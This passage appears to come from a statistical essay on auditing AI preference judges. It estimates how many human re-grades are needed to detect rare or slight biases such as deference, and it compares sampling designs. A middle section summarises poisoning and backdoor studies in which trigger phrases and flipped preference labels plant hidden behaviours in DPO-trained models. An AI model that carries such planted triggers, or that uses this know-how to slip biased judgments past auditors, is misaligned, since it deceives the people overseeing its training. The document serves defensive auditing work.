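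The tests in *Salmonella spp. transmission in a vertically integrated poultry operation* correctly cleared at least 99% of uninfected samples. Even so, at the lowest test sensitivity, the researchers could calculate a sample size for a prevalence of 1 in 100 only by assuming that the tests gave no false positives. By comparison, reviewers who just record whether they disagree with the AI's verdict clear only 75% of sound verdicts.

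Auditors can improve on this by asking reviewers whether the verdict seems to favour an attitude that the grading instructions don't call for, rather than whether they would have chosen the other response. Reviewers would then flag far fewer sound verdicts. The next table shows how much this helps at 80% power, assuming that reviewers still flag every biased verdict and that the developer knows the rate of false flags.

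| Sound verdicts that reviewers flag | Bias decides 1% | Bias decides 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 14,800 | about 1.5 million |
| 5% | about 3,900 | about 375,000 |
| 1% | about 1,000 | about 80,000 |
| none | 161 | 1,609 |

A narrower question probably also lowers reviewer sensitivity, because a reviewer who would have disagreed with a biased verdict may not notice that it involves values. The gain is still large for a bias of 1%. For a bias of 0.1%, even one false flag per hundred verdicts makes counting flags too unreliable to detect it, so reviewers have to read the flagged verdicts and look for a common pattern.

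### Limits that apply to any method

A cleverer analysis of the same tally would not help much. In *The Verification Tax* (2026), independent researcher Jason Wang proves lower bounds that apply to every possible way of analysing the data. The bounds are for a related task, checking whether a model is calibrated, which means, for example, that it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence.

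Wang's simplest proof compares two models that state the same confidence. One makes errors at the rate ε that its confidence implies, and the other at the slightly higher rate ε + δ. An auditor checks m answers and has to say which model produced them. The KL divergence between the two sets of possible results is about

mδ² / (ε(1 − ε)),

and while it stays well below 1, no method can reliably tell the models apart. This argument carries over directly to disagreement rates. With ε = 25% and δ = 1 percentage point, the expression reaches 1 at 1,875 re-grades. Demanding 80% power with 5% false alarms multiplies that by about eight, which gives roughly the 14,800 above.

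If the gap is as large as the error rate ε, the limit becomes m ≈ 1/ε, so miscalibration is undetectable until the sample is large enough to contain about one error. Discovery sampling scales the same way. If a fraction p of verdicts are biased, 1/p re-grades give a 63% chance of drawing at least one of them.

A bias of fixed size is easier to find when the judge has less ordinary disagreement. If the bias decides 1% of verdicts, cutting ordinary disagreement from 25% to 10% reduces the number of verdicts people must re-grade from 14,800 to about 7,200. Wang's conclusion that better models are harder to audit follows from looking for ever smaller gaps as the error rate falls, so it doesn't apply to a bias of fixed size.

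Wang also proves that, without correct labels, an auditor who sees only a model's answers and confidence levels can't tell whether it is well calibrated, because a badly calibrated model can produce the same ones. Asking another language model doesn't help. So a judge's own confidence can't show whether it agrees with people, and some human re-grading is unavoidable. But the theorem covers the worst case, in which the answers could bear any relation to the truth. A second judge that people have already checked on similar verdicts does provide some evidence. Wang's experimental support is also weak. One recurring result, a correlation of −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, is what a test on three data points gives, and so few points can hardly show anything.

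Wang also shows that checking a group that makes up 5% of the data takes 20 times as many labels as checking the whole. A bias about reporting wrongdoing is even harder to find with a random sample, because it can't appear on almost any of the sampled prompts. Reviewers can avoid the extra labeling if they know which prompts to pick.

### How small a share can change the policy?

The number of verdicts people must re-grade depends so heavily on p that a developer needs some idea of which values of p do harm. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupted preference labels.

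Randomly flipped labels do little damage if training allows for them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) flipped 10% to 30% of the labels in a set of 19,852 comparisons and trained a small model with a version of DPO that reweights the comparisons. This model still beat one trained by ordinary DPO on the clean labels, with win rates of 53% to 55%. But both *CompassDPO* (2026) and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that the performance of ordinary DPO drops quickly as the share of flipped labels rises.

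*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes such noise from an attacker flipping labels to steer the model towards a chosen behaviour. A judge's bias is more like the attack. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the widest set of experiments on such attacks in *PoisonBench*. They added the sentence "What do you think?" to the prompts in 3% of a preference dataset and edited the preferred responses to mention a target such as Tesla or Trump. After DPO training, they measured how much more often the model mentioned the target when the prompt included that sentence. Across 22 models, the increase, averaged over four targets, ranged from under 1 to 82 percentage points.

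Their second attack more closely resembles a rare bias. They added the same sentence to the prompts in 5% of another dataset and swapped the preferred and rejected responses in those examples. Depending on the model, the sentence lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points, on a scale where Llama-3-8B normally scores about 63. Honesty never fell by more than 12 points. Without the sentence, the models behaved almost normally in both attacks.

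Fu and colleagues also varied the corrupted share in the first attack from 0.01% to 5% and conclude that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model. Their own fitted curves suggest otherwise for the smallest shares. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B, the fit is

log f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is the frequency of mentions and r the corrupted share. Read as a natural logarithm, this gives 4.5% at r = 3%, close to the 5.6-point increase they measured. At r = 0.1%, it implies only 15% more mentions than with clean data, from a base of about 6 in 10,000. The share isn't the only thing that matters, however. When they replaced the sentence with the conspicuous word "SUDO" and kept the share at 3%, the increase for this model went from 5.6 to 97 points.

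Other studies report effects when a smaller share of the data is corrupted. According to *SAFER* (2025), a study of reward models, Pathmanathan and colleagues used DPO with 0.5% corrupted data to plant harmful behaviour, and Wu and colleagues manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of labels. Wu and colleagues' methods select which labels to flip, so a judge's bias would probably need to affect a larger share to have the same effect. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) found RLHF "surprisingly robust" to mislabelled preferences and suggests this may be because RLHF tolerates ordinary disagreement between annotators. Developers can't rely on accuracy scores to reveal the damage, because in *Best-of-Venom* (2024), reward models trained on corrupted data were as accurate on clean pairs as those trained without it.

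Some evidence suggests that the number of corrupted examples matters more than their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful questions when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of corrupted examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even strengthen the effect. They trained Gemma-3-4B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird and gets a name that fell out of use after 1838. At most 10% of the model's later replies to Michael on other subjects adopted a 19th-century persona. When they added 20,000 examples in which other users get current names, the figure rose to 77%. The contrast apparently taught the model that the old-fashioned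 style belonged to Michael. With 100 archaic examples instead of 600 and the same total number of examples, the figure was under 8%.

Both experiments trained models to imitate responses, so the numbers may not apply to preference labels. If the principle does apply, adding sound verdicts doesn't weaken the effect of a rare bias, and the fraction of verdicts audited matters after all. An audit that covers a fraction f of the dataset has a probability of about (1 − f)^D of missing all D biased verdicts, whatever the dataset's size. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, f must be about 3/D. That is 3% of the dataset if 100 biased verdicts are enough to do harm, and 0.5% if it takes 600. In a dataset of ten million pairs, 0.5% is 50,000 re-grades.

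For the running example, 0.3% is a reasonable p to plan for, since it is the smallest share with a reported effect. If reviewers recognise every biased verdict, the audit of 1,000 verdicts just reaches a 95% chance of detecting the bias. The audit of 5,000 reaches it even if they recognise only one in five. If reviewers only record whether they disagree with each verdict, detecting the bias with 80% power would take about 164,000 re-grades, more than the dataset contains.

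## How many must they re-grade to find a slight bias spread over many verdicts?

Reviewers can find a slight bias spread over many verdicts only by counting. They can't detect it from how often people agree with the judge, although that is the obvious thing to count.

Suppose two judges each agree with reviewers on 75% of pairs in which one response is more deferential than the other. The balanced judge picks the deferential response against the reviewer in 12.5% of pairs and the less deferential one against the reviewer in another 12.5%. For the tilted judge, these figures are 15% and 10%. Training on the tilted judge's verdicts pushes the policy towards deference, but the agreement rate is the same for both judges. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, doesn't distinguish them either. It is 0.50 for both if reviewers choose the deferential response half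 the time.

A judge can acquire a bias without changing how often it agrees with people. In the running example, the judge prefers the deferential response 53 to 47 on pairs where people split evenly. If the judge's choices are otherwise unrelated to people's, they disagree on 0.53 × 0.5 + 0.47 × 0.5 = 50% of these pairs. An unbiased judge would also disagree with people on 50% of them, as would a judge that always picked the deferential response.

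Practical advice on AI judges nevertheless often sets a minimum agreement rate. *RLAIF*, an informal set of online notes, recommends checking 5–10% of the AI's preferences against human labels and reconsidering the judge if agreement drops below about 75%. In the running example, that means at least 5,000 re-grades, which for the tilted judge would produce about 750 disagreements in favour of deference and 500 against. Chance would almost never produce such a split. An auditor who follows the rule therefore has enough data to detect the tilt, but passes both judges because the rule uses only the agreement rate.

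*Validation*, a checklist for developers, sets targets of at least 100 examples, split about evenly between passes and fails, and more than 80% accuracy. It also sets a target of more than 70% accuracy on the passes and on the fails separately, which gives some information about the direction of a judge's bias. But a judge that passes 95% of the responses people pass, and fails only 71% of those they fail, meets all three accuracy targets. On an even split, its accuracy is 83%, and it passes 62% of responses where people pass 50%.

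*Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was too generous as a judge, with a false-positive rate of 43%. Kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.48 after the researchers added one sentence asking for conservative judgments. The judge then agreed with people more, but kappa can't show whether its remaining errors still leaned towards approval.

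### Counting which way the disagreements go

McNemar's test uses only the discordant verdicts and asks whether they lean one way. Let n₊ be the number of audited verdicts in which the judge picked the response with the feature and the reviewer picked the other. Let n₋ be the number in which they did the reverse. The net tilt is

δ = (n₊ − n₋) / n,

where n is the audit count, for now with every audited pair differing in the feature. The net tilt equals the judge's rate of choosing the feature minus the reviewers' rate, because the verdicts on which they agree add equally to both.

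If the judge has no tilt, each discordant verdict is like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is

z = (n₊ − n₋) / √(n₊ + n₋),

and a value beyond ±1.96 gives a false alarm 5% of the time. In an audit of 1,000 verdicts with 250 discordant ones, the narrowest split that counts as significant is 141 to 109.

The required audit count follows in a few steps. Score each audited verdict +1 if it adds to n₊, −1 if it adds to n₋, and 0 if judge and reviewer agree. The average score is δ. Its variance is d − δ², where d is the discordant share, and this is practically d when the tilt is slight. Over n verdicts, the scores add up to about nδ, with a standard deviation of √(nd). For 80% power, nδ has to lie 0.84 standard deviations beyond the false-alarm threshold of 1.96, so

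nδ = 2.8 √(nd), which gives n ≈ 7.84 d / δ².

With d = 25%, detecting a tilt of 5 points takes about 780 re-grades, a tilt of 2 points about 4,900, and a tilt of 1 point about 19,600. The assumed 25% also fits a recent test of English-language judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges with human votes on 1,997 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers. The best judge matched the votes on 74.2% of pairs.

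The formula can also be solved for the smallest bias an audit of a given size can reliably detect. In the running example, this is 4.4 points for the 1% audit and 2 points for the 5% audit. If the judge favoured deference by 3 points throughout the dataset, the 1% audit would have a 47% chance of detecting it and the 5% audit a 99% chance.

That is optimistic, because the 53-to-47 preference applies to evenly matched responses. On a pair where people choose the better response nine times in ten, the same reward bonus shifts the judge's choices by only about one percentage point. Over the whole dataset, the tilt may be closer to 1.5 or 2 points, and detecting it would take between 4,900 and 8,700 re-grades.

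If the developer will accept at most a doubling of the odds of deference, checking the 1.7-point limit calculated earlier for β = 0.1 takes about 6,800 re-grades. For β = 0.02, the limit is about 0.35 points, and checking it takes 160,000 re-grades, more than the dataset contains.

The same reasoning applies to judges that give scores. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports both the signed average gap between judge and human scores and the average size of the gap, because positive and negative errors cancel in the signed average. The signed average takes the place of δ, and the variance of the gaps replaces d in the formula for n.

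### A non-significant result is not evidence of no bias

Researchers sometimes apply the paired test, but with samples too small for the conclusions they draw. *PersonalAI 2.0* (2026), a study of question-answering systems, used McNemar's test to compare an AI judge with human graders in 15 settings. The difference wasn't significant in 14 of them, and the researchers took this as validating the judge. For one system, they described the judge's evaluations as statistically equivalent to people's.

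The p-values and differences published for that system match disagreements that split, for example, 6 to 2 or 4 to 2 among about 100 questions. With 100 questions, a difference of less than six points can't be significant, and a six-point difference is significant only if every disagreement goes the same way. The one significant result was a difference of exactly six points. The other 14 comparisons therefore provide very little evidence about biases of a few points.

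A similar problem affects a check for favouritism in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026). Three people re-scored a sample of work that participants had produced with GPT or Claude models. The AI judge scored the GPT work 0.33 above the human average and the Claude work 0.15 above it. The researchers report this difference of 0.18 as not significant (p = 0.07). That p-value corresponds to a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.37, so the data are as compatible with twice the observed favouritism as with none. If the true difference is 0.18, the check would need a sample about 2.4 times as large to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

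A judge that agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other may still have a slight bias. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable behaviour in AI models, six annotators each labelled 30 responses, with two people per response. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge is about as consistent as a person. But with 90 responses and 13% disagreement, a bias would have to be roughly 8 to 11 points before this comparison was likely to detect it.

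### Features on which few pairs differ

A pair helps an auditor measure deference only if one response is more deferential than the other. If a share f of pairs differ in deference, a random audit needs n/f pairs to get n useful ones. The table gives the total number of re-grades needed for 80% power when people and the judge disagree on 25% of the useful pairs.

| Net tilt among useful pairs | All pairs differ | 20% differ | 5% differ |
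|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 780 | about 3,900 | about 15,700 |
| 3 points | about 2,200 | about 10,900 | about 43,600 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 24,500 | 98,000 |
| 1 point | 19,600 | 98,000 | 392,000 |

If only a fifth of pairs differ in deference, the 5% audit's chance of detecting a 3-point tilt falls from 99% to 47%. Re-grading only the pairs that differ avoids this loss of power, but somebody has to identify them first.

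Some traits are hard for people to label consistently. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that measures which traits a preference dataset rewards. For ten traits, two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs of responses without seeing each other's labels or the AI's. On average, they agreed 88% of the time on which response showed a trait more. They agreed much less on whether the responses differed in the trait at all, with a kappa of only 0.09 for politeness and 0.10 for confidence.

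Mislabelled features also shrink the tilt that an auditor measures. If a labeller marks the wrong response as the deferential one with probability e, some cases move from n₊ to n₋ and others move the opposite way, so the measured tilt is (1 − 2e)δ. With e = 12%, the audit needs about 1.7 times as many re-grades. An AI labeller can introduce much larger errors. Findeis and colleagues had AI models rate how much more casual GPT-5.1's style was than GPT-4o's, on a scale from −1 to 1. A Gemini model gave a score of 0.03, and a Claude model gave 0.63.

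### Tilts on rewritten responses

The number of re-grades an auditor should plan for depends on how large real biases are. Much of the evidence on their size comes from experiments that rewrite responses to isolate one feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to exaggerate a feature in a response and then to rewrite the result without it. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers gave the same kinds of pairs to four reward models and three general-purpose language models.

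The reward models preferred the longer response in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They preferred the response with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. The general-purpose models chose the more sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. These are tilts of 25 points or more. Even if the judge and people disagreed on half the pairs, about 60 re-grades would be enough to detect a tilt of 26 points.

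The disagreement rate reveals little about the tilt. On the sycophancy pairs, for example, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 40.6% of the time, but chose the sycophantic response slightly less often than people did.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a larger test called JudgeBiasBench. They started with pairs of responses in which people had already chosen the better one. For biases of style, an AI model removed a feature from the better response and added it to the worse one. For other biases, they made different changes, such as telling the judge that 90% of people prefer the worse response. A stronger model then checked most of the altered pairs and discarded those in which the better response no longer seemed better. The test covers 12 biases, with 291 to 500 pairs for each.

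The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate, the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it ranged from 1.7% for superfluous detail to 22.1% for attractive formatting, with 5.5% for emotional tone and 8.1% for sycophancy. Because judges are inconsistent, some verdicts would flip even without the change, so Zhou and colleagues also report flips from wrong to right and apply McNemar's test to the two counts. The net shift is the difference between the counts divided by the number of pairs.

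| Judge | Accuracy before | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Bias sensitivity rate | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 1,087 | 118 | 35.2% | 21.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 766 | 303 | 22.2% | 10.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 444 | 222 | 11.8% | 4.9 points |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 476 | 273 | 12.3% | 4.5 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 384 | 291 | 10.2% | 2.1 points |
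| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 588 | 161 | 23.3% | 14.2 points |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 288 | 243 | 11.4% | 1.5 points |

The last two rows are reward models, which Zhou and colleagues tested on nine of the biases and 3,004 pairs. They tested the other models on all twelve biases and 4,504 pairs. The two reward models are equally accurate, but one shifts over nine times as far as the other. The Skywork model's shift of 1.5 points had a p-value of 0.056, so 3,004 pairs weren't quite enough to establish it.

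Accuracy is still some guide to bias when judges differ widely in ability. Across the eight judges that Yang and colleagues tested for position bias, the more accurate ones changed their verdict less often when the two responses swapped places (correlation −0.957). The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts, while the MiniMax models changed between 12% and 15%. Position bias matters less for values than these rates suggest if the developer shuffles the order of responses. A preference for the first response then favours deference as often as it opposes it, so it increases d but doesn't change δ.

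The direction of a bias can also change between generations of judges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, and padded some of the correct ones from about 170 words to 480. An older model favoured the padding, but several newer ones penalised it, apparently because their developers had tried to train out a preference for length. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) also found that language-model judges favour shorter answers more than people do. An auditor who tested only for a preference for long answers would miss a bias against them, so the formula uses a two-sided test.

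Fein and colleagues also tested for a bias against expressed uncertainty, which is closer to a value. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. A policy trained on such rewards would learn to sound confident whether or not it was right.

### Tilts on ordinary responses

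Exaggerated rewrites make a bias easy to see, but most pairs in a preference dataset differ less, and in several ways at once. Findeis and colleagues analysed 10,000 ordinary pairs from MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo each judged every pair. They scored how strongly a set of verdicts favours a trait by multiplying kappa by the share of pairs that differ in that trait. Because they set chance agreement at 50%, half the difference between two sets' scores is how much more one set favours the trait than the other, averaged over all pairs.

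| Trait | Human annotators | GPT-4 Turbo | Implied tilt of GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.30 to 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.5 to 4 points |
| More structured | 0.22 to 0.26 | 0.29 | 1.5 to 3.5 points |
| More formal | 0.10 to 0.13 | 0.17 | 2 to 3.5 points |
| More bold and italics | 0.15 to 0.17 | 0.21 | 2 to 3 points |

Of about 40 traits, these are among the five that differ most between annotators. So tilts of one to four points look realistic on ordinary responses, and a tilt of 20 points would be exceptional. The 1% audit would miss most of these realistic tilts, and the 5% audit would catch the larger ones if most pairs differed in the trait. But the evidence is mainly about style, and GPT-4 Turbo is an old judge. Nobody seems to have measured a newer judge's preference for deference or loyalty on ordinary pairs with similar precision.

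### Noisy reviewers and biased reviewers

Reviewers' mistakes affect the calculation differently depending on whether they are random. Random mistakes mainly raise d. Suppose a judge departs from people's considered view on 15% of pairs, and each reviewer departs from it at random on 10%. The judge and a reviewer then disagree on 22% of pairs, and the number of re-grades needed to detect a 2-point tilt rises from about 2,900 to 4,300.

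Having three people grade each pair and taking the majority verdict cuts the random error to about 3%. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, three people rated each output, and the judge matched their average better than they matched one another, probably because averaging removed some of their noise. But for detecting a slight bias, having reviewers grade more pairs once each is more efficient. With three re-grades per pair, the audit in the example would need about 3,300 pairs instead of 4,300, but about 10,000 re-grades instead of 4,300.

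Reviewers' random errors can also make an unbiased judge look tilted. If people's considered view favours the deferential response in 40% of pairs, reviewers who err on 10% will choose it in 42%, because random errors move any measured preference closer to an even split. A judge that reproduced the considered view perfectly would then seem tilted against deference by 2 points, which is as large a tilt as the 5% audit can detect. To estimate this effect, the developer can have a second reviewer independently grade some of the same pairs.

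The effect makes the MultiPref results harder to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo showed the same preferences as the human annotators, mostly more strongly. Fewer random errors alone would produce this pattern, but Findeis and colleagues suggest instead that the AI follows simpler rules than people do.

A bias that reviewers share with the judge shrinks δ, and collecting more re-grades doesn't restore it. If the judge favours deference 5 points more than the developer wants and the reviewers favour it 3 points more, the audit measures a tilt of only 2 points. Detecting that tilt takes 4,900 re-grades instead of 780, and even a perfect measurement would understate the judge's bias by more than half. In MultiPref, GPT-4 Turbo's tilt towards length is 3 to 4 points when measured against experts but only about half a point against non-experts. If disagreement is 25% and nearly all pairs differ in length,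 detecting the tilt takes at most about 2,200 re-grades with expert reviewers, but about 78,000 with non-experts.

*Polyrating* (2024), a system for ranking models, gives similar results. It estimates that longer answers raise a model's rating by 41 points with human judges and 48 with AI judges. If these ratings work like chess ratings, the AI judges' preference for length would raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent by about 7 percentage points. Human judges share most of that preference, so re-grading by humans would show a net tilt of only about 1 point.

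Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* advises developers to prefer thirty labels from an expert to 300 from non-experts. Thirty labels usually protect less well against random error, because they match the power of 300 only if experts disagree with the judge a tenth as often as non-experts do. With 25% disagreement, thirty labels would reveal a bias only if nearly every disagreement went the same way. The advice makes more sense if the non-experts share the judge's bias, since even 300,000 of their labels would reveal little or none of it.

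## How should the audited verdicts be chosen?

The counts above are for a simple random sample, in which every verdict is equally likely to be re-graded. That is the safest design when a developer has no specific bias in mind. A developer who suspects a bias on one topic can learn far more about it from the same number of re-grades by drawing more of them from that topic.

### Over-sampling a suspect topic

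Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 prompts in the running example concern conflicts at work. On those prompts the judge has a net tilt of 10 points towards the employer, and on the rest it has none. The tilt averages half a point over the whole dataset. A simple random audit of 1,000 verdicts would have a 6% chance of detecting this tilt, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

Stratified sampling divides the dataset into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample of a chosen size from each. If the sample sizes are proportional to the group sizes, 50 of the 1,000 re-grades fall on workplace prompts. The developer could instead take 500 from the workplace prompts and 500 from the rest. The table compares these designs, assuming 25% ordinary disagreement throughout the dataset. Its two rare-bias rows cover the case where a bias towards loyalty decides 100 verdicts outright, all on workplace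 prompts.

| | 50 workplace, 950 other | 500 workplace, 500 other |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting the 10-point tilt on workplace prompts | 29% | 99% |
| Chance of drawing a verdict that the rare bias decides | 64% | over 99.9% |
| Chance of catching one if reviewers recognise one in five | 18% | 87% |
| Smallest tilt reliably detected on other prompts | 4.5 points | 6.3 points |
| Smallest tilt reliably detected over the whole dataset | 4.4 points | 6.0 points |

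Over-sampling makes the audit less sensitive everywhere else. For the whole dataset, the 1,000 re-grades provide only as much information as about 550 from a simple random sample.

The developer also has to undo the over-sampling when estimating the overall tilt. Score each audited verdict x_i as +1, −1 or 0, as in the count of discordant verdicts, and let π_i be the probability that the audit draws it. The estimate is

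(1/N) Σ x_i / π_i,

where N is the size of the dataset and the sum runs over the audited verdicts. Here π_i is 10% for a workplace verdict and about 0.53% for any other, so each audited workplace verdict stands for 10 verdicts and each of the others for 190. A plain average of the 1,000 scores would come to about 5 points, ten times the true figure.

This Horvitz–Thompson estimator works with any known probabilities, so the developer can set higher ones for verdicts that a keyword filter or a second judge marks as suspect. But the estimator cannot account for a verdict whose probability is zero, and very small probabilities make it erratic. If π_i is 0.01%, a single disagreement moves the estimate for the whole dataset by 10 points. For this reason, *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum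 probability for every item.

If the aim is only a precise average over the whole dataset, the best sample size for each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation within it. *TS-Neyman* (2026) credits this rule to the statistician Jerzy Neyman. When people and the judge disagree equally often on every topic, the rule makes sample sizes nearly proportional to group sizes, so over-sampling the suspect topic is worthwhile only if the developer cares about that topic in its own right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that auditors can't apply the rule directly, because the standard deviations depend on labels they don't yet have.

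One option is to use the machine's own confidence to choose which verdicts to audit. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on datasets that people had fully labelled, hiding the labels and revealing only those a sampling method selected. Sorting items into ten bins by automatic score and sampling each bin proportionally worked well. On three preference datasets, sampling without the bins gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher.

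Shifting labels towards the bins where the scores implied the most uncertainty was much less reliable. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect ranged from halving the error to raising it by 72%. In the worst case, the scores implied almost no uncertainty in the top bin, so its quota fell from 25 labels to five, although people rejected 23% of the answers in it. A judge that made systematic errors with high confidence would misdirect an audit in the same way.

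### Several verdicts on one prompt

Re-grading several responses to one prompt saves reading time but calls for the correction that Stevenson gives for animals from one herd, known as the *design effect*. With m verdicts on each prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, it multiplies the number of re-grades needed by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If each prompt has eight responses, as is common in reinforcement learning, and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.4, so 1,000 verdicts give about as much precision as 420 independent ones.

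For a rare bias that depends on the topic, ρ is close to 1, because the bias affects either all eight verdicts on a prompt or none. At eight verdicts per prompt, the 1,000 verdicts cover only 125 prompts. If the bias affects one prompt in a thousand, the chance of drawing any biased verdict is 12%. Drawing one verdict from each of 1,000 prompts would raise that chance to 63%.

A little clustering can still be efficient when the bias is diffuse. If ρ = 0.2 and reading a new prompt takes as long as grading one response, re-grading two responses per prompt gives the most information per hour. Re-grading eight gives about a third less than re-grading two.

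Reviewers create clusters too, since each has their own leanings. If 25 reviewers re-grade 200 verdicts each and the correlation within a reviewer's grades is only 0.01, the design effect is about 3, so the 5,000 re-grades give about as much precision as 1,700 independent ones. Using more reviewers with fewer verdicts each would reduce this loss.

### What the judge's other verdicts can add

The judge scores every item, but people re-grade only a sample. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) treats this as two-stage sampling and combines the two sets of ratings with a *doubly robust* estimator. The estimator predicts the human grade of every item from the judge's rating, then corrects the predictions using the errors found in the human sample, each weighted by 1/π_i, where π_i is the item's probability of selection. The result is valid if either the predictions or the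 selection probabilities are right. In an audit the developer sets the probabilities, so poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) is a close relative. Let Ŷ be 1 when the judge picks the more deferential response and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the same for the reviewer. To estimate how often people would pick the deferential response, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses

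θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷ_j − Y_j),

where p̂ is the judge's rate over the items that only the judge has graded, and the sum runs over the m items that people have graded too. Each term of the sum is +1, −1 or 0, exactly as in the net tilt. The correction is therefore the judge's bias itself. Someone evaluating a model wants θ and subtracts the bias to get it, whereas someone auditing the judge wants the bias.

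The variance of θ̂ makes the consequence plain. With n items graded only by the judge, and with d for the share of discordant verdicts and δ for the net tilt, it is

p(1 − p)/n + (d − δ²)/m.

Extra machine labels raise n, which shrinks only p(1 − p)/n. The uncertainty about the judge's bias relative to human graders is (d − δ²)/m, where m is the number of human grades, so a million more verdicts from the same judge would not reduce it.

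The judge's existing verdicts help a little. By chance, the re-graded sample may contain too many judge verdicts for the deferential response, but the developer knows the judge's rate over the whole dataset and can adjust for the difference. In the running example, if the choices split about evenly, the judge's and reviewers' choices have a correlation ρ of 0.5. The best adjustment then removes ρ², or a quarter, of the variance, which reduces the re-grades needed to detect a 2-point tilt from 4,900 to about 3,700.

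Drawing half the audit from verdicts for the deferential response and half from verdicts against it gives the same saving with no fitted adjustment. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu and colleagues) found a similar overlap between sampling and adjustment. When the sample was already drawn from ten score bins, the best linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5.3%. Both methods require first labeling which response is more deferential in all 100,000 pairs.

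A different judge can add more, because its verdicts may help predict what the reviewers would say. If a second judge raised ρ² from 0.25 to 0.4, detecting the 2-point tilt would take about 2,900 re-grades. The gain is smaller when the judges make the same errors.

### How many human grades the published guidance asks for

Kim's sample-size formula starts from n*, the number of human ratings a study would need without any machine ratings. Adding machine ratings lowers that number towards a minimum of n*(1 − ρ²). For n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, the minimum is 60, and a study needs 100 human ratings with 400 machine ratings, or 65 with 2,000. With the same n* and the running example's ρ² of 0.25, the minimum would be 150.

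Kim also works out how to divide human ratings between two equal groups of items when the machine predicts people's ratings well in one (ρ² = 0.8) and poorly in the other (ρ² = 0.3). With 1,000 machine ratings, a total of 94 human ratings is enough, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. The largest saving from unequal rates in her comparisons was 12.9%. She warns that if a pilot study overestimates ρ², the main study will be too small.

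Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition in a comparison, and his software reports no results with fewer than 15. From simulations, he concludes that a judge is worth using alongside people when ρ² is at least 0.4, where it increases the effective number of human labels by about half. He concludes that it isn't worth the trouble below 0.2. The judge in the running example falls between these two thresholds. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of judges that rate how well AI does occupational tasks, judge scores added only a little precision to the human ratings.

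Arawjo's minimum keeps a corrected test from producing too many false alarms, but 30 labels are still far too few to detect a slight bias.

His worked example shows that a correction can reverse a result even when the judge's agreement with people looks excellent (here 0.83, where 1 is perfect). A simulated judge that favours long answers compares two versions of a writing assistant on 60 items and scores the plainer version 0.08 points lower out of 25. After correction with 15 human labels per version, the plainer version leads by 1.43 points, close to the true lead of 1.5 built into the simulation.

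### Re-grading what the judge is unsure of

Another design sends people the verdicts in which the judge has least confidence. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, give such a design a formal guarantee. Their algorithm audits every decision whose confidence falls below a threshold and spot-checks the rest at a small random rate γ. When a spot-check finds an error, the threshold rises sharply, and when an audit below the threshold finds one, it falls slightly. The share of all errors that escape audit then settles close to a target α. The gap is at most

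(1/η + 1/γ) / (expected number of errors),

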